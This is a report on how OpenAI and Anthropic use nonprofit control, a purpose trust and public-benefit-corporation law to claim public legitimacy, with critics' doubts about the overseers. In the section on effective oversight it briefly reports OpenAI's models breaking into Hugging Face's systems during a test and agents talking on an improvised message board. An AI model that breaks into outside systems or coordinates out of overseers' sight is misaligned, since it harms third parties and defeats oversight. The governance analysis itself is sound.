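# Nonprofit Control and Public-Benefit Trusts as AI Labs' Claims to Public Legitimacy

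## The legitimacy objection and the legal forms offered in reply

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are American companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Both sell their products for profit and have raised very large sums from investors, but neither has an ordinary company's legal structure. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, trustees elect part of the board of directors through a special share that carries votes but no economic rights. Both companies offer these arrangements as reasons to trust private firms with a technology that may bring decisive military and economic power.

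Anthropic's founders wanted such an arrangement as a restraint built into the company itself. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that the laws and norms constraining other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI companies. The three lawyers helped design the trust as the company's outside counsel, so theirs is a friendly account.

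The legitimacy objection is that a private company has no right to hold decisive power over the public, however well it behaves, because the public did not authorize it and cannot hold it to account. A restraint that only improves the company's behavior does not answer this objection.

### The objection as an argument

The objection rests on three premises:

1. Frontier AI may give whoever controls it decisive military power.
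2. Such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it authorized it and can hold its holder to account.
3. The owners and managers of a private company meet neither condition.

If all three are true, then a private company whose AI did confer such power would have no right to hold it.

The premise about military power is a forecast. "Decisive" here means enough to prevail over any opponent, including states, and nobody has shown that an AI company has such power today. The companies do describe the technology in terms that come close. In its prospectus, the document given to investors before a public sale of shares, Anthropic anticipates AI with "tremendous and potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", as quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The phrase covers far more than war and makes no specific claim about it.

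NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives more concrete signs. Anthropic restricted access to one of its models, Claude Mythos, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Since late 2024 the company has also supplied models to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a defense contractor. These facts show that the models are militarily useful, but that falls well short of decisive power. Faster progress might close the gap. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from the company's use of AI tools in its own research. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building better AI systems, a lead of a few months could grow into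 one that rivals cannot close. This remains a conjecture, but the premise claims only that it may happen.

The premise about legitimacy is a moral claim, so no experiment can confirm it. Its appeal comes from a view many people already hold about states, that an army answering to no elected government is alarming even when its generals are decent. Authorization is the act or procedure by which people subject to a power give someone the right to hold it. Accountability is the ability of those affected, or their representatives, to demand reasons from power-holders and to sanction or remove them. Under the premise, legitimacy requires both, so a company with only one would still fail. The test is also hard for governments to meet, because the people subject to decisive military power could live anywhere, and most of them have no vote in the United States.

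The premise describes how private companies ordinarily work. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint executives, and the public takes part in neither step. Customers can stop buying, but people a weapon is used against don't have that option because they aren't the customers. Governments can regulate companies, and an effective regulator would make companies somewhat accountable to the public. But NPR describes US federal regulation as a vacuum, and the experts it interviewed said that society relies heavily on AI executives to make consequential decisions about the risks of their own products.

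The legitimacy objection can be pressed without accusing anyone of behaving badly. Early in 2026 Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. An objector can applaud that refusal and still ask what entitled a company's executives to decide the matter. The objection also differs from the worry about concentrated power, which the companies themselves voice. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Altman's concern is how many hold the power, whereas ten companies holding it without anyone's authorization would trouble the objector about as much as one.

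### Purpose, accountability and authorization

A company's legal structure might provide three different things, and people arguing about OpenAI and Anthropic often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A public purpose is a binding statement that an organization exists to benefit people other than its owners. It specifies what the people in charge ought to pursue, but not who those people are or what happens if they pursue something else.

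Accountability is always to particular people, who need the standing to ask questions and the means to act on the answers. The directors of an ordinary company are accountable to shareholders, often strictly. This does not help members of the public who own no shares, so the objection concerns accountability to those affected or their representatives.

Authorization concerns where the right to hold power came from. A judge with life tenure has it because elected officials run the appointment procedure, although hardly anyone can remove the judge afterwards. A hospital run by a charity has a public purpose and a state official overseeing it, but its directors lack authorization because the town never voted them in. That seems acceptable, since a hospital board cannot coerce the town. The objection applies to AI labs only because of the kind of power that frontier AI may give them.

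A defender of the labs can accept the demand for authorization and accountability and argue that an unusual structure meets it well enough. Alternatively, the defender can reject the demand and argue that a binding purpose guarded by independent people is sufficient. Both replies depend on what the legal forms require.

### What shareholders and directors ordinarily owe each other

In an ordinary company, shareholders put up money in exchange for shares, which usually carry a claim on profits and a vote in the election of directors. The board of directors makes the major decisions and appoints the executives who run the business from day to day.

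Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after another's interests. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and must not put their own interests ahead of those of the company and its shareholders (the duty of loyalty). Shareholders who have paid for their shares owe the directors almost nothing in return and may vote in their own interest. The main exception is a controlling shareholder, whom the courts restrain from using that control to exploit the others.

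Delaware law governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public only so far as this also serves the shareholders' financial interests. The limit tightens when control of the company is up for sale, and directors must then follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price available. Lawyers call this rule Revlon, after the takeover case that established it.

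Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the point for La Nación with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis argued, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties because it so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. Delaware boards have more room to refuse an unwelcome bid than this suggests, but the hypothetical helps explain why a company with a mission might want different rules.

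### Charities

A charity exists to benefit the community and has no owners. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* explains this legal form in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Courts there interpret "charitable purpose" broadly to include relief of poverty, education, religion, health, the work of government, and other purposes that benefit the community. The benefit must reach a significant part of the community, not just chosen individuals.

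A charity can earn a lot of money, but it cannot distribute profits to anyone. Its assets must permanently serve its charitable purpose, so if the directors dissolve the charity, they must pass its assets to another nonprofit with the same or a similar purpose. In return for these restrictions, a charity can qualify for exemption from income tax.

A charity can also own shares in a business. Outside investors may receive profits, while the charity must use its share of the proceeds for its purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, held interests in OpenAI's business worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that this makes the foundation the largest charity in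 the United States.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, who would ordinarily replace a bad board. State law partly makes up for this by having the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, oversee charities. In California, *Section 12598* of the Government Code (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. Most charities must register with that office and file reports. If a charity's directors ignore its purpose, the attorney general is the main party who can sue them.

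### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with no cap on investor returns. In California, the same term refers to the legal form that charities usually take. This report uses "PBC" only for the Delaware kind.

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation that must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Such effects include artistic, educational, environmental, medical and technological ones. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly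 develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

The legal difference from an ordinary company lies in what the directors must weigh. They have to run a PBC in a way that balances:

- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The Delaware Code does not weight or rank the interests that directors must balance. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director an interested party. Directors owe no separate duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. These rules give boards wide discretion, and they protect a board that favors profit over the mission as much as one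 that gives up profit for it.

The leading court decision on these duties is *Drakes Landing*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery issued in July 2026. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower was running out of cash, and two of its existing lenders offered a rescue loan with the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each. The last funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Full conversion would have raised the lenders' holding from about 25% of the company to about 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted the offer, and other shareholders sued, claiming that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

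The court ruled for the directors. According to Cooley, it reasoned that a duty to seek the best price cannot coexist with a duty to balance three interests, so the Revlon rule does not bind the directors of a PBC. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes the judge as calling their standard of conduct "slightly different" from that of ordinary directors. Under this ruling, the board of a company like Anthropic could prefer a lower bid from a more careful buyer. But the shareholders who sued wanted more money and never alleged that the committee had ignored the students or the mission, so the ruling gives little guidance on how a court would treat a board that did.

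PBC status also binds less tightly than a charity's purpose. In 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority of shareholders to turn a PBC back into a conventional company, although a company can write stricter terms into its own certificate. A PBC has to report to its shareholders only once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, measured against objectives and standards that its own board adopts. It need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require this. Only shareholders who hold enough stock can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty.

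### Purpose trusts

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property and must manage it on terms set by someone else. The familiar kind benefits named people, called beneficiaries, such as a grandchild whose inheritance the trustee manages until the grandchild is an adult. Beneficiaries have strong reason to watch the trustee.

A purpose trust serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Delaware allows a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", even if the purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person would benefit, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The trustees may use the property only as intended. The form therefore suits a company that wants trustees to protect an aim as broad as the good of humanity without making the trust a charity or giving anyone a claim to the proceeds.

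Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is of this type. Its purpose mirrors the company's, and its trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. Its main asset is a single Class T share, which carries votes in director elections but no economic rights. The trustees therefore pursue the trust's purpose by choosing directors and do not run the company.

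A purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue to enforce it, so the right to sue goes to an "enforcer" named in the trust document or appointed by a court. Anthropic's trust document gave that right to the company and to groups of substantial, long-standing shareholders.

### Which lab uses which form

OpenAI combines a charity with a PBC. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business, according to The Conversation. The Foundation holds this power through a special Class N share. OpenAI Group has not gone public, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready to in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

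Anthropic combines a PBC with a purpose trust. It completed its initial public offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its stock trades on Nasdaq. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through one Class F share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Lab | Body | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
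| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Charity | Controls who sits on OpenAI Group's board |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group | Delaware PBC, not listed | Runs the business |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Delaware purpose trust | Elects and removes part of Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq | Runs the business |

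## The labs' case that a binding mission and independent overseers suffice

OpenAI and Anthropic chose different legal forms but defend them with much the same reasoning, partly because some of the same people developed it. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to Time. The 2018 Charter is still the most ambitious statement of what a lab might owe the public.

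### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", whereas a company's would usually be to its shareholders.

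OpenAI argues that people who fear AGI in the wrong hands should still build it, because advocacy alone would not be enough and an organization has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. But another lab at the cutting edge also speeds up the race, which OpenAI feared would leave no time for safety precautions. Its Charter therefore makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

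The promise bears on legitimacy because OpenAI claimed that someone careful should hold the power, not necessarily OpenAI itself, and offered to step aside. Still, OpenAI would decide whether a rival counted as value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In its updated principles of April 2026, OpenAI softened its language, moving from commitments of its own towards suggestions to the whole industry, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

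### Why neither a charity nor an ordinary company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its founders expected donations to pay for the research. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, explains why this did not work. Progress turned out to depend on computing power, and GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much as GPT-1 had two years earlier. OpenAI also had to compete for engineers with companies that could pay far more. By 2018, the lawyers wrote, the board saw that rising costs threatened the mission, and that better-funded companies with no commitment to safety would overtake a lab that relied on donations.

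An ordinary company could have raised the money, but its investors would have had the final say. OpenAI (2019) wrote that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance, so it created a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and gave the rest to the charity. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake, and the paperwork opened with large purple boxes stating this. OpenAI said it would merge with a value-aligned organization even if that meant paying its investors nothing.

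OpenAI also let only a minority of its directors hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Anthropic later built its trust around the same principle, that people who stand to profit from a decision should not make it.

Anthropic was a company from the start. Morley and colleagues explain that its founders believed it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Vox in 2023 that the main obstacle to safety research was the difficulty of running experiments on frontier models. Such models are expensive, so on this view a lab that wants to study them needs investors. Vox noted that readers might find this reasoning "more than a little self-serving". The need for capital explains why both labs took investors' money, but whether the world is safer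 with these labs at the frontier is a separate question that no choice of legal form can settle.

### The shared argument

The two companies' statements add up to an argument in four steps:

1. Competition rewards AI companies for speed and does not charge them for harm to outsiders.
2. Directors who answer to people without a financial stake can refuse steps that are profitable but dangerous.
3. A public purpose in the company's founding document protects those directors when shareholders object.
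4. A company built this way will therefore serve humanity's interest when the stakes are highest.

Anthropic made the fullest case for the first step when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its argument relied on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot bargain in this way. Anthropic thought that AI might create externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity itself.

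Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that a company gains an economic advantage while it has the best model on the market, but that its researchers grow more confident a model is safe the longer they test it before launch. Each extra week of testing costs the company money and helps protect the people an unsafe model would endanger, who pay nothing for the delay.

The second step is to change whom directors have to please. Anthropic pointed out that stockholders hold all the usual means of disciplining directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. PBC status gives the public no comparable power over the board. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder," trustees who own no equity and would in time choose most of the directors. A director deciding whether to launch a doubtful model would then need the confidence of people who gain nothing from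 the launch.

Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme events. They could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had reasons to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant a rival reached the market first. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to get involved in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually coincide. The trust's power grew in stages because Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance and that its effects on outsiders increase as it matures.

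The trust's designers wanted trustees who were independent of the company but still close to it. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers reassess them often. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, though Israel told Vox that executives could not veto the trustees' choices.

OpenAI's arrangement fits the second step less well, because the OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in the business it controls. That stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when a recapitalization turned the capped-profit company into OpenAI Group. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* and presented the stake as a strength, because the more OpenAI succeeded as a company, the more the Foundation would have for its philanthropic work. The Foundation planned to begin with a $25 billion commitment to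 health and to making society more resilient to AI. Its directors cannot take any of this money for themselves. Still, a charity has a reason to favor growth when its grants depend on a company's value. Anthropic's trust doesn't have that reason, because its share has no economic rights.

For the third step, both companies rely on the balancing duty of PBC directors and warn investors in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Vox that the company might not suit investors who cared only about their return. Anthropic also cautions in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. As an example of its restraint, the company says it chose not to develop image and video generators to keep its computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders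 to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That decision probably lost it some sales, but it is weak evidence for the argument because an image generator is hardly the kind of dangerous product that only a disinterested board would turn down.

The fourth step does not quite follow from the others, which show at most that directors can refuse a dangerous action without being removed or losing a lawsuit. Whether they will do so depends on who they are and what rival labs are doing. Anthropic has tried to address this by pointing to its founders, and OpenAI by comparing itself to its competitors.

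### The founders as stewards

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a way to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. But the company also gives its seven co-founders a narrow majority of the vote on general shareholder matters because, The Straits Times reports, it considers them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

A steward looks after something that belongs to others, so the word suits a company that claims to act for humanity. Anthropic presented the trustees as reliable because they own no stock. The founders own a great deal of it, although they have pledged to give 80% of their personal holdings to charity, so the case for them depends instead on their experience and commitment.

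The two ideas can work together, with the founders protecting the company from outside investors who want faster profits and the trustees guarding against the founders. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone whom the mission does not bind. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But if a financial stake makes people unreliable guardians, as the 2023 argument assumed, voters should be wary of the founders too, though less so if the founders promise to give away most of their fortunes.

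### OpenAI's comparison with its rivals

OpenAI's recent defense depends more on who would replace its leaders than on their character. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" after the recapitalization, and that OpenAI has the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". The second claim compares OpenAI with other companies, so it could be true even if OpenAI's governance isn't very good.

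In a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers warned that AGI might end up controlled by a few powerful people and companies that did not put the public first. They noted that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in a single year and Google $75 billion, and that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had raised more than $12 billion for his rival company, xAI. Many potential investors, they said, had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure. They concluded that OpenAI needed ordinary shares to keep up, and that charitable control would preserve its mission. They also described xAI as a public benefit corporation, so OpenAI's distinguishing feature was its control by a charity.

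In April 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to investigate what he called Elon Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission was weeks from trial. The attorneys general had reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization and decided not to object after the company made commitments about its governance. Kwon argued that the lawsuit was about "whether there is room in the industry" for a company with the mission and structure that OpenAI had agreed with the two states, or whether it must give up that ground to Musk and his allies, NDTV Profit reported.

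Kwon was trying to hurt an opponent in court, but his argument has some force. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, the public may be better off if a company controlled by a charity builds it first. This is a reason to prefer OpenAI to xAI, but being better than a rival does not give OpenAI a right to the power AGI would bring.

### The limits that the labs acknowledge

Neither company says its structure guarantees a good outcome. Anthropic called the trust "an experiment" in 2023 and said it was not ready to hold it up as an example for others. Morley and colleagues call it a "modest experiment". OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed.

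Anthropic's designers wanted a trust that would be hard to dismantle, but they also knew that new institutions rarely work the first time. The 2023 design therefore let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues describe this "failsafe" as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. It is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but it also means that if nearly all the investors disagreed with the trustees, the investors could win.

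The 2026 prospectus is more defensive in tone, as prospectuses usually are. Anthropic told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in 318 pages. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic also said its structure had no direct precedent among public companies.

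The two labs differ over what PBC status demands. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that OpenAI Group "is required to advance its stated mission". Israel told Time that the same legal form gives Anthropic's board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected the mission. Israel's description is closer to how the law works in practice, since the directors decide how much weight to give the mission.

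Both companies also accept that governments have a role. Anthropic said that the law had yet to catch up with AI, which implies that its trust partly substitutes for missing rules. The large AI companies have since proposed regulation, though the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik dismisses their plan as "tantamount to self-regulation".

Competition gives the labs another reason to want rules that bind everyone. On the blogger thezvi's reading of the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other labs do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry slows. If that reading is right, independent directors can refuse a particular launch but can do little about the race between labs, the danger OpenAI singled out in its Charter.

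### Serving people without asking them

The argument addresses the demand for a public purpose by explaining how a board could turn down money for humanity's sake and stay in place despite angry shareholders. Most boards would find this difficult.

Independent oversight also provides some accountability, mostly inside the institutions. Anthropic's trustees can remove the directors they elect, but the trustees choose their own successors, and the company and its larger stockholders hold the right to enforce the trust. OpenAI has some outside accountability because attorneys general supervise its charity. Neither company gives the people its technology affects a way to remove anyone.

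The labs offer very little on authorization. Morley and colleagues compare how the trustees choose their successors to how a hospital's directors choose theirs, but a hospital board cannot coerce anyone. Taylor writes that the most powerful technology must reflect "the world's collective interests", and a board could try to meet that standard without consulting anybody. A guardian similarly serves a child's interests without needing the child's vote. But courts can remove guardians, and they do not appoint one for an adult merely because someone else might choose more wisely.

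Kwon's appeal to the October agreements comes closest to a claim of public authorization, because voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But the two officials were reviewing a charity's restructuring, and they decided not to oppose it. That is much less than granting a company the right to hold decisive military power. Most of the people subject to such power would also live outside those two states.

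## The critics' case that the overseers are too weak or answer to no one

The labs' case depends on overseers who can stop a company from doing something profitable but dangerous. At OpenAI these are the Foundation's directors, and at Anthropic they are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Some critics doubt that the overseers could stop anything important, while others worry that they could and that nobody would be able to overrule them.

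### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed giving control of its business to a new public-benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI's nonprofit would have kept some shares and spent its money on causes such as health care, education and science. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by law professors, former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and nonprofits, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The signatories included three Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

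The signatories argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, because the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and grants to schools and hospitals do not do that. They imagined a nonprofit founded to keep nuclear technology safe that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the proceeds on other good causes.

They also warned that the attorneys general would lose the power to enforce the directors' duty to the public. Only the PBC's shareholders could then sue, and they would have strong financial reasons to tip the balance towards profit.

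OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to compete for investors and staff. The signatories replied that competitiveness matters to the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins, and that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in the legal duty it wanted to shed. This was a good answer to the plan at the time, but it has less force against the structure OpenAI eventually adopted, which kept part of that duty.

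In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not for Private Gain (2025), a follow-up letter, asked what kind of control this would be. Until then the charity had managed the business itself, whereas a controlling shareholder mostly just chooses directors, who have legal duties of their own. If a PBC's directors conclude that their duty to balance interests requires them to put profit first in some decision, the charity can fire them, but their replacements will face the same facts and duty and may feel bound to decide the same way. The letter's organizers therefore wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the company's certificate of incorporation. They called the ordinary PBC duty "toothless in practice" because no reported case had enforced a company's public benefit in more than a decade.

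The attorneys general secured much of what the campaign wanted. Under the October 2025 agreements, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's organizers, welcomed the stronger oversight but regretted that the nonprofit had given up its exclusive right to govern AGI.

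The group still had several complaints:

- The mission takes priority only in safety and security decisions. It does not in other areas where profit may conflict with it, such as lobbying.
- An unpublished document apparently defines the committee's powers, so outsiders cannot tell how far they reach.
- The Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution.
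- Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the letters, thought the last of these seriously weakened the Foundation's power to hire and fire OpenAI Group's directors, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the directors' duty to the mission partly made up for that loss of power.

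Other groups were more concerned about the charity's assets. In their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations accused OpenAI's charity of letting assets meant for the public go to private profit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the petition rested on serious misconceptions. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, wanted the assets to go to a charity independent of the company. That would protect the assets, but a charity without votes in OpenAI could not stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

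Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, said after the recapitalization that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

### Doubts about Anthropic's trust

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, raised a similar doubt about Anthropic in his 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, including the terms on which stockholders could override the trustees. He argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

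The trustees' hold on power depended largely on how large a majority of stockholders the failsafe required. They would be fairly secure if it required nearly every stockholder, including the founders, but if a few large investors could quickly assemble the majority, those investors could take the trustees' power away. Anthropic had still not disclosed the figure in May 2026, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

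A company that cites its trust as a reason for public confidence has to let the public see how the trust works. Anthropic's secrecy does not prove that its trust is weak, and the company may have had ordinary commercial reasons for keeping the information private.

### Conditions for effective oversight

These complaints suggest four conditions that outsiders can check:

1. The overseers are different people from those they oversee.
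2. They have their own staff and sources of information.
3. The people they oversee, and investors who want more profit, cannot remove them.
4. They have used their power at least once.

The April letter asked for the first two and added that the board needs enough expertise to recognize when the company departs from its mission. It also asked for a staff and budget suited to overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

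The overseers should be different people from those they oversee, because a director who sits on both of OpenAI's boards would have to vote to dismiss himself. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who were not on OpenAI Group's board. In September 2026 there was still only one, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic does better, since none of its trustees was also a director when Fried and Reiter examined the company. However, they list Daniela Amodei among the four directors the trust had appointed, and as Anthropic's president she cannot independently check its management.

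Whether overseers learn of a problem in time depends on their staff and the information they receive. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and Not for Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business, although it had hired people to make grants. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI employees had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee. Its right to halt a release would be of little use if it heard about such problems only after an attack.

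The condition about removal is harder to apply, because someone should be able to dismiss a corrupt or incompetent overseer, but critics worry that overseers could also be dismissed for putting the mission first. At OpenAI Group, shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year by a two-thirds vote. Not for Private Gain warned that these shareholders could use this power against directors they considered too devoted to the mission.

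There is now some evidence against Weissman on how the committee has used its power in the past. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused a delay on many other occasions. So the committee does more than approve whatever management brings it. But Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back, so his testimony is little guide to what would happen if a delay threatened a major product and management refused.

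A lack of vetoes would also be hard to interpret. Managers might drop risky plans because they expect the committee to object, or the committee might never object to anything. Outsiders could tell the difference only if OpenAI published the committee's requests and the reasons for them.

### Guardians without principals

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, agree that overseers may do too little. They give the usual explanation that the company needs investors, partners, founders and employees with shares, all of whom can press for profit. But they argue that overseers may also do too much.

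Some critics call people like OpenAI's Foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for a social mission. Ordinary directors are agents whose principals, the shareholders, can dismiss them or tie their pay to the share price. The critics describe guardians as "agents without principals" because investors cannot easily replace them, and no one can reward them for serving the mission well when there is no agreed measure of what benefits humanity. A guardian who misjudges the mission, or confuses it with a personal cause, may therefore carry on for a long time.

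Fried and Reiter define Ben & Jerry's risk as the chance that guardians will harm investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. Both harms are necessary, because if investors lose money but the mission benefits, the arrangement may have worked as its designers intended. The name comes from the ice cream maker, whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories. The attempt cost the company's owner, Unilever, dearly and ended with the local seller gaining permanent rights.

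Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. The attempt put the investors' entire stake at risk, yet Altman returned within days, most of the directors left, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left the company. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have acted for reasons unrelated to safety, but consider the outcome equally bad in that case.

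Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's current structure leaves the risk in place, because its directors must ignore profit on safety and security matters, which come up in many AI projects. But they do not expect another crisis soon. The new directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. Over decades, though, Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow, because nobody can predict who the guardians will be or what they will care about.

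Their remedy is a "kill switch", a failsafe that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's 2023 design did. They predict that few companies will deliberately adopt guardians without one.

These critics also warn regulators not to count on companies to install guardians. If only one or two labs have them, rivals without guardians will take the profitable projects those labs give up. This point weakens the labs' case more than the comparison with ice cream does, because it would hold even if every guardian were wise.

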